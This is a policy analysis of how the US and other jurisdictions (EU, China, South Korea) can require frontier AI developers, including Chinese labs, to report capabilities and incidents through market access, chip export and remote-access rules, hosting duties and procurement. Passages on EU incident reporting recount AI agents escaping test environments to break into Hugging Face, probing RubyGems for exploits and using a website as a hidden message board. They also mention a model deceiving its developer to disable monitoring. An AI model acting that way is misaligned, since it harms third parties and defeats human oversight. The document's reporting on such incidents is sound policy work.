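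The executive branch might be able to impose such a condition on Chinese developers without a new statute. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block or restrict transactions involving information technology from "foreign adversaries". The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. However, the emergency-powers statute behind the order exempts "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An AI developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

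US leverage depends on how much the developer earns from Americans. The hypothetical laboratory in Hangzhou sells $12 million a year to Americans. If 30% of that is profit, leaving the market would cost it $3.6 million a year. It would probably pay $1 million for a representative and a report, but it would leave if compliance cost $5 million or exposed it to closure under China's Data Security Law. It could also keep selling without filing anything. The US government could then order American payment companies and app stores to stop dealing with it, which would cut off most ordinary customers but not those who bought access through a reseller in another country.

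The condition would work best on developers from friendly countries, such as the French company Mistral, because they have more to gain from American customers and face no Chinese secrecy law. It would have little effect on a downloadable model whose developer sells nothing to Americans, and none on a model that stays inside a laboratory.

### How the threat of delisting opened Chinese audit files

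The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 shows that the United States can sometimes overcome Chinese secrecy rules by restricting access to an American market. Since 2002, US law has required the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges to accept inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that Congress created. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented full inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

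In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had fabricated about $310 million in sales. Congress passed the Act that December. The law put pressure on the listed companies, even though the Chinese government was blocking the inspections. If the PCAOB could not fully inspect a company's auditor for three consecutive years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would prohibit trading in the company's shares.

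The PCAOB determined in 2021 that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections (Winston & Strawn, *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*). About 200 China-based companies faced a trading ban (Miller Canfield, *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*). On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an inspection agreement with China's securities regulator and Ministry of Finance.

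The board then tested whether China would honour the agreement. According to the PCAOB (2022), more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned enterprises, which China had previously closed to inspection. Complete access meant that the PCAOB could choose the firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see unredacted papers, keep what it needed, and interview everyone involved.

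On 15 December 2022, the board concluded that it had obtained complete access, which restarted the three-year clock. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the period to two years. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, stressed that the board's conclusion concerned access to the auditors and not the quality of their work. The final inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of these seven audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors reviewed only eight audits and had considered risk when choosing them, so the result does not show that seven in eight Chinese audits are deficient.

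The threat worked partly because so much money was at stake. Chinese companies listed in the United States were together worth about $1 trillion in early 2023, and the SEC could stop trading in their shares without help from a foreign court. The Chinese government wanted its companies to keep access to American investors, and it had the power to let the inspectors in. The demand was also specific enough that the PCAOB could find out within weeks whether China was complying.

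Two weeks before the agreement, however, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced plans to delist from the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, because it removed some of the most sensitive audit files from the PCAOB's reach.

Congress could use a similar threat against Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York. It would not work on Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, or on DeepSeek, which has no listed shares. An AI developer with a few million dollars in American revenue has nothing comparable to lose in the US market. Chinese officials may also consider a model's results on cyberattack tests much more sensitive than a company's accounts. Any comparable US leverage over such a developer probably comes from the computing power it needs to train its next model.

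### Advanced chips and rented computing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch license exports of sensitive goods, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The United States also claims authority over many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are. An export licence can carry conditions, so the Commerce Department could require a buyer to report on models it trained with the chips, and could refuse future licences if the buyer did not comply.

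The department already attaches other conditions to some chip exports. In January 2026, it replaced a presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing of the chips in the United States, customer screening by the Chinese buyer, and a cap on shipments to China at 50% of the quantity sold for use in the United States. None of these conditions requires a buyer to report what its models can do.

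A reporting condition on H200 sales would have produced little information in 2026 because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on the chip. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia stopped the shipments, which had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

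#### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, and many used data centres in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. A regulator keeps more leverage over rented chips than over sold ones, because a data centre can cut off a customer who stops filing reports, whereas a chip already in China works without permission.

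The Commerce Department proposed a rule on cloud computing in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report known cases of foreign persons training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. The provider would have made the report, so the government might have learned about a training run even if the laboratory wanted to keep it secret.

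A provider's records can show the scale of a project but not what the model can do. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 2,000 chips running for 90 days can perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, close to the number used to pretrain Z.ai's GLM-5. But the provider may not know whether the customer is training one large model or running many smaller jobs, and it would not normally see the results of the customer's safety tests.

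The department never finalised the proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it rested on a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order, which removed much of the basis for the training reports, but the 2021 order could still support identity checks. Even a revived rule would not cover a data centre operator in Malaysia that owned its chips and was not reselling an American company's service.

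#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to foreign data centres. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a centre that switches its chips from Malaysian customers to a Chinese developer may need a licence.

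The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s.

At the sustained rate used above, 750 chips would take about a year to match the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The chip rule can therefore cover laboratories that the American disclosure laws miss. But it adds up computing only within one data centre or across "linked" centres that share work. A laboratory could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected centres without crossing the threshold. That would be a poor way to pretrain one large model, but it could work for running separate experiments or generating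 training data.

Chip suppliers must find out who uses the data centres they supply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers are expected to keep records of each data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any customers. If a data centre cannot supply enough information, the exporter may be presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. Losing access would be serious for an operator that needs to replace its hardware every few years.

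The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department previously advised that export controls did not cover computing services, because the provider sends no controlled goods, software or technology to the customer. It now says existing rules already prohibited some of these arrangements, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

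Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority to control a foreign person's use of American-controlled chips over a network (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The Senate sponsors' announcement (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) stated that the department had no authority under current law to require a licence for this use. A company challenging the November rule would surely quote that statement. The Senate version may also leave gaps. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that it defines cloud services too narrowly.

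Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Two of them relate directly to reporting. The AI Overwatch Act includes limits on remote access, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories.

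| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer-identification rule | Identity checks and reports of large foreign training runs | Proposed in January 2024; never finalised |
| H200 export policy | Licences for China, with conditions on buyers and volumes | In force since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that supply substantial computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
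| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January; not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | At least an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China; limits on remote access | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill; not law |

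None of these measures requires a developer to report its model's capabilities. Most aim to keep computing power from Chinese companies, which conflicts with using access to it as leverage. A developer has no reason to file reports if the United States will refuse it chips anyway.

Under the November rule, the department reviews licence applications case by case, so it could license a data centre on condition that its Chinese customers report the results of specified cyber and biology tests before releasing a model. The United States would then be helping those customers to train the models it was worried about. That might be worthwhile if they could train the same models on Chinese chips anyway, but not if they needed the data centre to do it.

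### Duties on American hosts and distributors

American courts can easily reach the cloud companies that host foreign models. Congress could bar these companies from running a model above a chosen threshold until its developer files a report.

The 2024 law on TikTok worked in a similar way. It barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. At that rate, an American company that illegally provided a model to 50,000 users could owe up to $250 million. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement that year, so a severe penalty is not enough if the government does not want to impose it.

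The hosting company has much more to lose than the model's developer. DeepSeek receives no payment when an American cloud company runs its published weights, unless the two have a separate agreement. It might file a report to keep its models popular with American programmers, or it might do nothing. American customers would then lose their hosted service, and the government would still have no report.

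Congress could instead require the host to test the model. The host's engineers have the weights, so they could measure the model's hacking skills and how easily someone could remove its refusals. But if 20 companies hosted the same model, their evaluations would mostly repeat one another and CAISI's own work. Charging the hosts for one shared evaluation would be cheaper.

Hosts could contribute more by reporting serious misuse, since neither the developer nor CAISI can see what happens on the hosts' servers. If a customer used Kimi K3 to attack a bank, for example, the host could report the attack within 72 hours and preserve the records. Congress would have to decide how closely hosts must monitor customers, many of whom choose a private service because they do not want anyone reading their data.

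Repositories that distribute downloads would know even less, because they do not see how people use the files. A legal duty to block downloads would also raise a First Amendment question. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are protected too. A determined user could still get the files from a Chinese repository and run them privately, so host reports would cover many ordinary businesses and careless attackers but few careful attackers.

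### Conditions on government purchasing

The federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts and has broad authority to decide what it buys. It could require every supplier of an AI product to identify the underlying model and provide its capability report. This would cover an American coding tool built on a Chinese base model, regardless of how much of the training compute went into the base model. A contractor that knowingly submitted a false report to obtain payment could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

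Congress could extend the condition beyond the products that agencies buy. A 2018 law bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even in an unrelated part of the business. A similar rule for AI could require a contractor to obtain reports for every foreign model it uses internally. The contractor would probably find it easier to replace a model than to persuade a laboratory in Beijing to file a report, so the government would reduce its exposure without learning more about the model.

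Purchasing rules also take a long time. In the defence act for fiscal year 2023, Congress restricted federal purchases of certain Chinese semiconductors. The council that writes procurement rules did not propose the detailed regulation until February 2026, with an effective date of December 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bill Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers*. The article also describes a new bill on parts for fibre-optic networks, which would allow another five-year transition and renewable waivers where no trusted supplier exists. AI developers could release several generations of a model before a rule on that timetable took effect.

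### What each condition could obtain from three kinds of developer

The table assumes that Congress has set a trigger low enough to cover the model and that the developer has no American assets.

| Condition | Foreign company selling access | Downloadable model | Laboratory that never releases its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to Americans | A developer's report, if American profits exceed the cost of complying | Nothing, unless the developer also sells a service to Americans | Nothing |
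| Chips and rented computing | A developer's report, if it needs the computing and can get a licence | The same report, possibly before the weights are public | Notice of a large training run, and perhaps a report |
| Hosts and distributors | Nothing while the developer uses its own foreign servers | The host's tests and misuse reports; the developer's own report only if it values American hosting | Nothing |
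| Government purchasing | A report, if the developer wants federal customers | The contractor's disclosure and tests | Nothing |

Only the computing condition applies to a laboratory that never releases its model. That condition would fail if the laboratory trained on Chinese chips at home or hid its identity behind an intermediary. A military laboratory with its own computers would have no reason to comply with any of the four conditions.

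### Retaliation, lost customers and copies already in circulation

A government cannot recall downloaded weights, and a host's duty to report may begin only after the most dangerous users have copies. This is a serious objection to relying on hosts for early warning. It applies less to a reporting requirement for access to computing power, which the government could impose before training begins. A report on weights already in circulation could still help hospitals and banks prepare, and a developer that wants American hosting for its next model would have a reason to report earlier.

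China could also retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified "countermeasures" after the November chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing has little power to demand reports from OpenAI or Anthropic by threatening their Chinese sales, because neither company offers its models in China, but it could pressure American companies that make or sell other products there.

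If the United States required foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative and submit unredacted test results, India could demand the same from Google. Such demands are more likely to affect American AI companies in countries where they have many customers. Complying with different forms, deadlines and secrecy rules in ten countries would be a much larger burden than complying with one country's rules. The United States could limit this risk by demanding only information that it would let its own companies give to other governments. That would include a public release report, since the leading American companies already publish system cards, but not detailed instructions for reproducing a cyberattack.

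American companies could lose customers even without foreign retaliation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreign persons. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, warned that the administration's restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors win foreign customers. The order restricted access and did not require a report, but a badly designed reporting condition could have the same effect.

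A foreign developer could respond to such a condition by withdrawing from the United States. Americans would lose a product, and the government a possible source of information. Congress can make this less likely by asking for something the developer can provide and allowing enough time. The audit law gave Chinese companies three years before a trading ban, which left time for Washington and Beijing to negotiate. Three years would be too long for AI models that improve every few months, but 90 days would be reasonable for a developer to appoint a representative and file a first report.

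## What the European Union, China and South Korea require

To sell their most capable models in the European Union, foreign developers must already appoint a local representative and report on those models. China and South Korea also have reporting rules, but China's mostly concern the content a model produces, and South Korea's apply to few models, if any.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European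 Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The Commission, the EU's executive body, can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has probably passed this lower threshold. Its pretraining took about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, so later training equal to about 6% of that amount would take it past 10^25. For an earlier model, V3.2, DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much compute for later training as for pretraining. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, are below the threshold based on their pretraining figures, but the Commission could still designate them.

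The EU also treats products built on another company's model differently. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. An American company that added three times Kimi K2.5's training compute, as in the earlier example, would far exceed that threshold. It would probably also have systemic-risk duties, because the combined total is above 10^25 operations.

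The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

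#### What developers must report

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice can be due before training ends because developers reserve computing power long before they use it, according to the Act's recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

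The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds Amazon and xAI, although xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, contained no Chinese developers.

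A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. By the release date, it must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the report. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

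The Model Report is much more detailed than the disclosures American state laws require. It must contain all the test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also justify its decision to release the model and describe what would invalidate that justification. An official could use these materials to notice that a reassuring score came from a test in which the model refused to try.

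The report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ in capability. In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level that any of its existing models has reached. These forecasts could give European officials several months' warning of a dangerous capability, which tests of released models cannot provide.

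#### Confidentiality and foreign developers

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law that applies to the company requires them. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public receives only a summary, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore learn far more through the Code than American officials do through state law, but the public may learn no more than it would from a system card.

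A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties, including this one, unless their model has systemic risk.

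The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

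Collecting such a fine from a Chinese laboratory with no European assets would be as hard as collecting an American fine. The Commission could instead restrict the model's sale in the EU. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. That seems right for a company with many European customers, but a restriction would have little effect on the use of weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

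The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient. It did not have this power in May 2026, when it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

#### Models that escape during testing

The EU AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that rule was not written with a model that leaves a closed test and attacks another company in mind.

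This became a practical problem in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Lawyers quoted by Euronews argued that the Act did not cover such incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the lawyers' reading of the text is simpler, because OpenAI intended the test to stay inside a sealed environment. MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating.

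In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident must be reported is most uncertain when the laboratory has never sold the model in Europe and does not plan to.

CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that, according to officials, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. But OpenAI did not file reports on two other incidents. In one, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit flaws there. In the other incident, its agents used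 a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

#### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

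One set of requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. But according to Mondaq, the group of more than 30 received the questions about training data and copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether any Chinese company had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities.

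The AI Office also demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation, again citing Euronews. The Commission had not announced a violation or a penalty against either company by mid-October.

### China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They have no compute threshold. A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials consider most public chatbots to meet this condition.

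The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, receives the filing through its provincial offices. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. Apps that use a model from one of those services go through a simpler registration with the local office. The CAC publishes the names of approved services but not their test results, and the measures require officials to keep trade and state secrets confidential.

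#### What the security assessment tests

China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

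The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To prevent the model from passing by refusing everything, the company also asks at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

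These tests measure what a model will say rather than what it can do, so a model could build browser exploits as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and still pass. The 2024 document advised companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no test or threshold for any of these abilities.

Other Chinese documents deal with catastrophic risks more directly. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises companies but does not require them to report to anyone. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers, keep the models secure and be more open about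 their safety work. The commitments have no deadlines or penalties.

Chinese regulators may know more about these models than the rules suggest, since they can inspect a company and ask about its training data and algorithms. But the published requirements do not show that regulators regularly receive results on cyberattack or biological capabilities. An American official who obtained a Chinese company's complete security assessment might therefore find that most of its hundreds of pages cover forbidden speech and few cover hacking.

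#### Internal models, open weights and foreign services

The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that uses its model only internally therefore has nothing to file, and neither does a laboratory in Hangzhou that sells only to Americans.

Open-weight models are not exempt. A company that runs DeepSeek's published weights as a public chatbot has to complete the filing or registration, but it is unclear whether uploading the weights alone counts as a service to the public. DeepSeek and its main rivals also run chatbots for Chinese users, so they have to file anyway.

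If a foreign service reaches people in mainland China without complying, the CAC can have it blocked. This gives China strong control over what its residents can use, but almost no information about models whose developers don't offer them there.

#### Incident reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's generative AI measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. That duty would cover a chatbot that spread banned political material, but it may not cover one that secretly copied itself to another server.

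China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, come closer. They require most network operators to report an incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours if it is serious enough, for example if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules apply equally to AI companies and online shops, so a report about a stolen model must cover the break-in but not the model's capabilities.

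### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the American laws, it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations for its safety duties. Under the implementing decree, these duties apply only to systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials said no model yet met all three conditions.

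A company whose system does meet them must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which decides the details of the submission. The Act does not require the company to publish the results or to file a separate report for each incident.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users or the South Korean market. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($7 million), or an average of at least 1 million South Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's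 own.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer would probably comply to protect its business in South Korea rather than to avoid the fine. The law's wording covers open-weight developers that supply AI to others, but probably not a company that uses a model only internally.

The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute to test models by agreement with developers. Japan asks companies to cooperate with the government under its AI Promotion Act of 2025 but does not fine those that refuse.

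| Question | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | At least 10^26 operations, plus advanced technology and serious, widespread risk |
| What must the company report? | Notice, safety framework, Model Report, serious incidents | Algorithm details, security assessment, illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents under general law | Results of risk assessment and risk management |
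| Who receives it? | The Commission's AI Office | The CAC and its provincial offices | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| What stays confidential? | The full framework and Model Report; the public may get a summary | Test results; the public sees a list of services | The submitted results, unless the company publishes them |
| How does it reach foreign developers? | EU representative, fines, restrictions on sale | Blocking of services that do not comply | Domestic representative for larger companies, small fines |

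### A release trained with 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a company in Shanghai with $1 billion in annual revenue decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU's Code and plans to offer the model in Europe, China, South Korea, California and New York. Training begins on 1 April on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the company releases the model on 1 September.

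On these chips, training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about three days and finish after about 58. But the company has known since 1 March that the model will exceed the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts.

| Place | Report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice of a systemic-risk model | 15 March | European Commission |
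| EU | Safety framework | Final by 12 April, then five business days to hand it over | AI Office |
| EU | Model Report | 1 September, or an interim report then and the full one by 22 September | AI Office |
| EU | Summary of training content | 1 September | Public |
| China | Security assessment and filing | Before launch, in practice | CAC, through its Shanghai office |
| South Korea | Results of risk assessment and risk management, if the ministry's other conditions apply | Set by the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |
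| California and New York | Release report | 1 September | Public |
| California and New York | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT |
| New York | Registration | Before the company develops, deploys or operates the model in the state | DIGIT |

The company must also appoint representatives in the EU and South Korea and publish a safety framework for the two American states.

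Much of this work overlaps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks. All nine called for companies to write a safety framework, publish at least some of it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The Shanghai company could therefore write the EU's Model Report first and take most of the American and South Korean material from it. Only the Chinese assessment would need largely separate tests.

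There is also some value in having several recipients, because each can notice what the others miss. Testing the same capability several times in slightly different ways, however, would waste effort. If 20 specialists spent a month on biological tests for the European Union, repeating the work for South Korea with a different scoring rule would take them away from examining the next model.

### A theft of model weights

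At 9 a.m. on Monday 4 October 2027, the same company discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights from its servers, though nobody has been hurt.

| Place | Report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cybersecurity incident, if serious enough | 1 p.m. the same day | CAC's Shanghai office |
| South Korea | Network intrusion, if it affected the service offered there | 9 a.m. on 5 October | Ministry of Science and ICT, or the Korea Internet & Security Agency |
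| United States, if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced | Critical safety incident | 7 October | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU, under the Code | Initial report | 9 October | AI Office |
| California and New York | None, because nobody was hurt | – | – |

South Korea's general law on information networks gives companies 24 hours to report an intrusion. In China, a company whose model weights were stolen might argue that it has suffered no direct loss, since it still has its own copy. A cautious lawyer would tell it to report anyway, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train has lost much of its commercial value.

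The EU's five-day deadline comes from the Code, while the Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident, set out by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention stolen weights. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a theft of weights until someone used the model to cause harm. The AI Office could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property, but no European court has yet decided the question.

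After the initial report, a Code signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then the weights could be on thousands of computers, so the first report matters most for warning others.

### Where the definitions differ

The EU and the American states also differ on which harms developers must report. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. Under the Code, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. New York probably wouldn't require a report unless the developer had also lost control of the model, because one death is far below the state's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

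New York's law also covers some events that the EU's may not, such as a model deceiving its developer to disable monitoring. If no harm followed, the same event would be a near miss under the Code. The developer would have to consider updating its Model Report but might not have to file an incident report.

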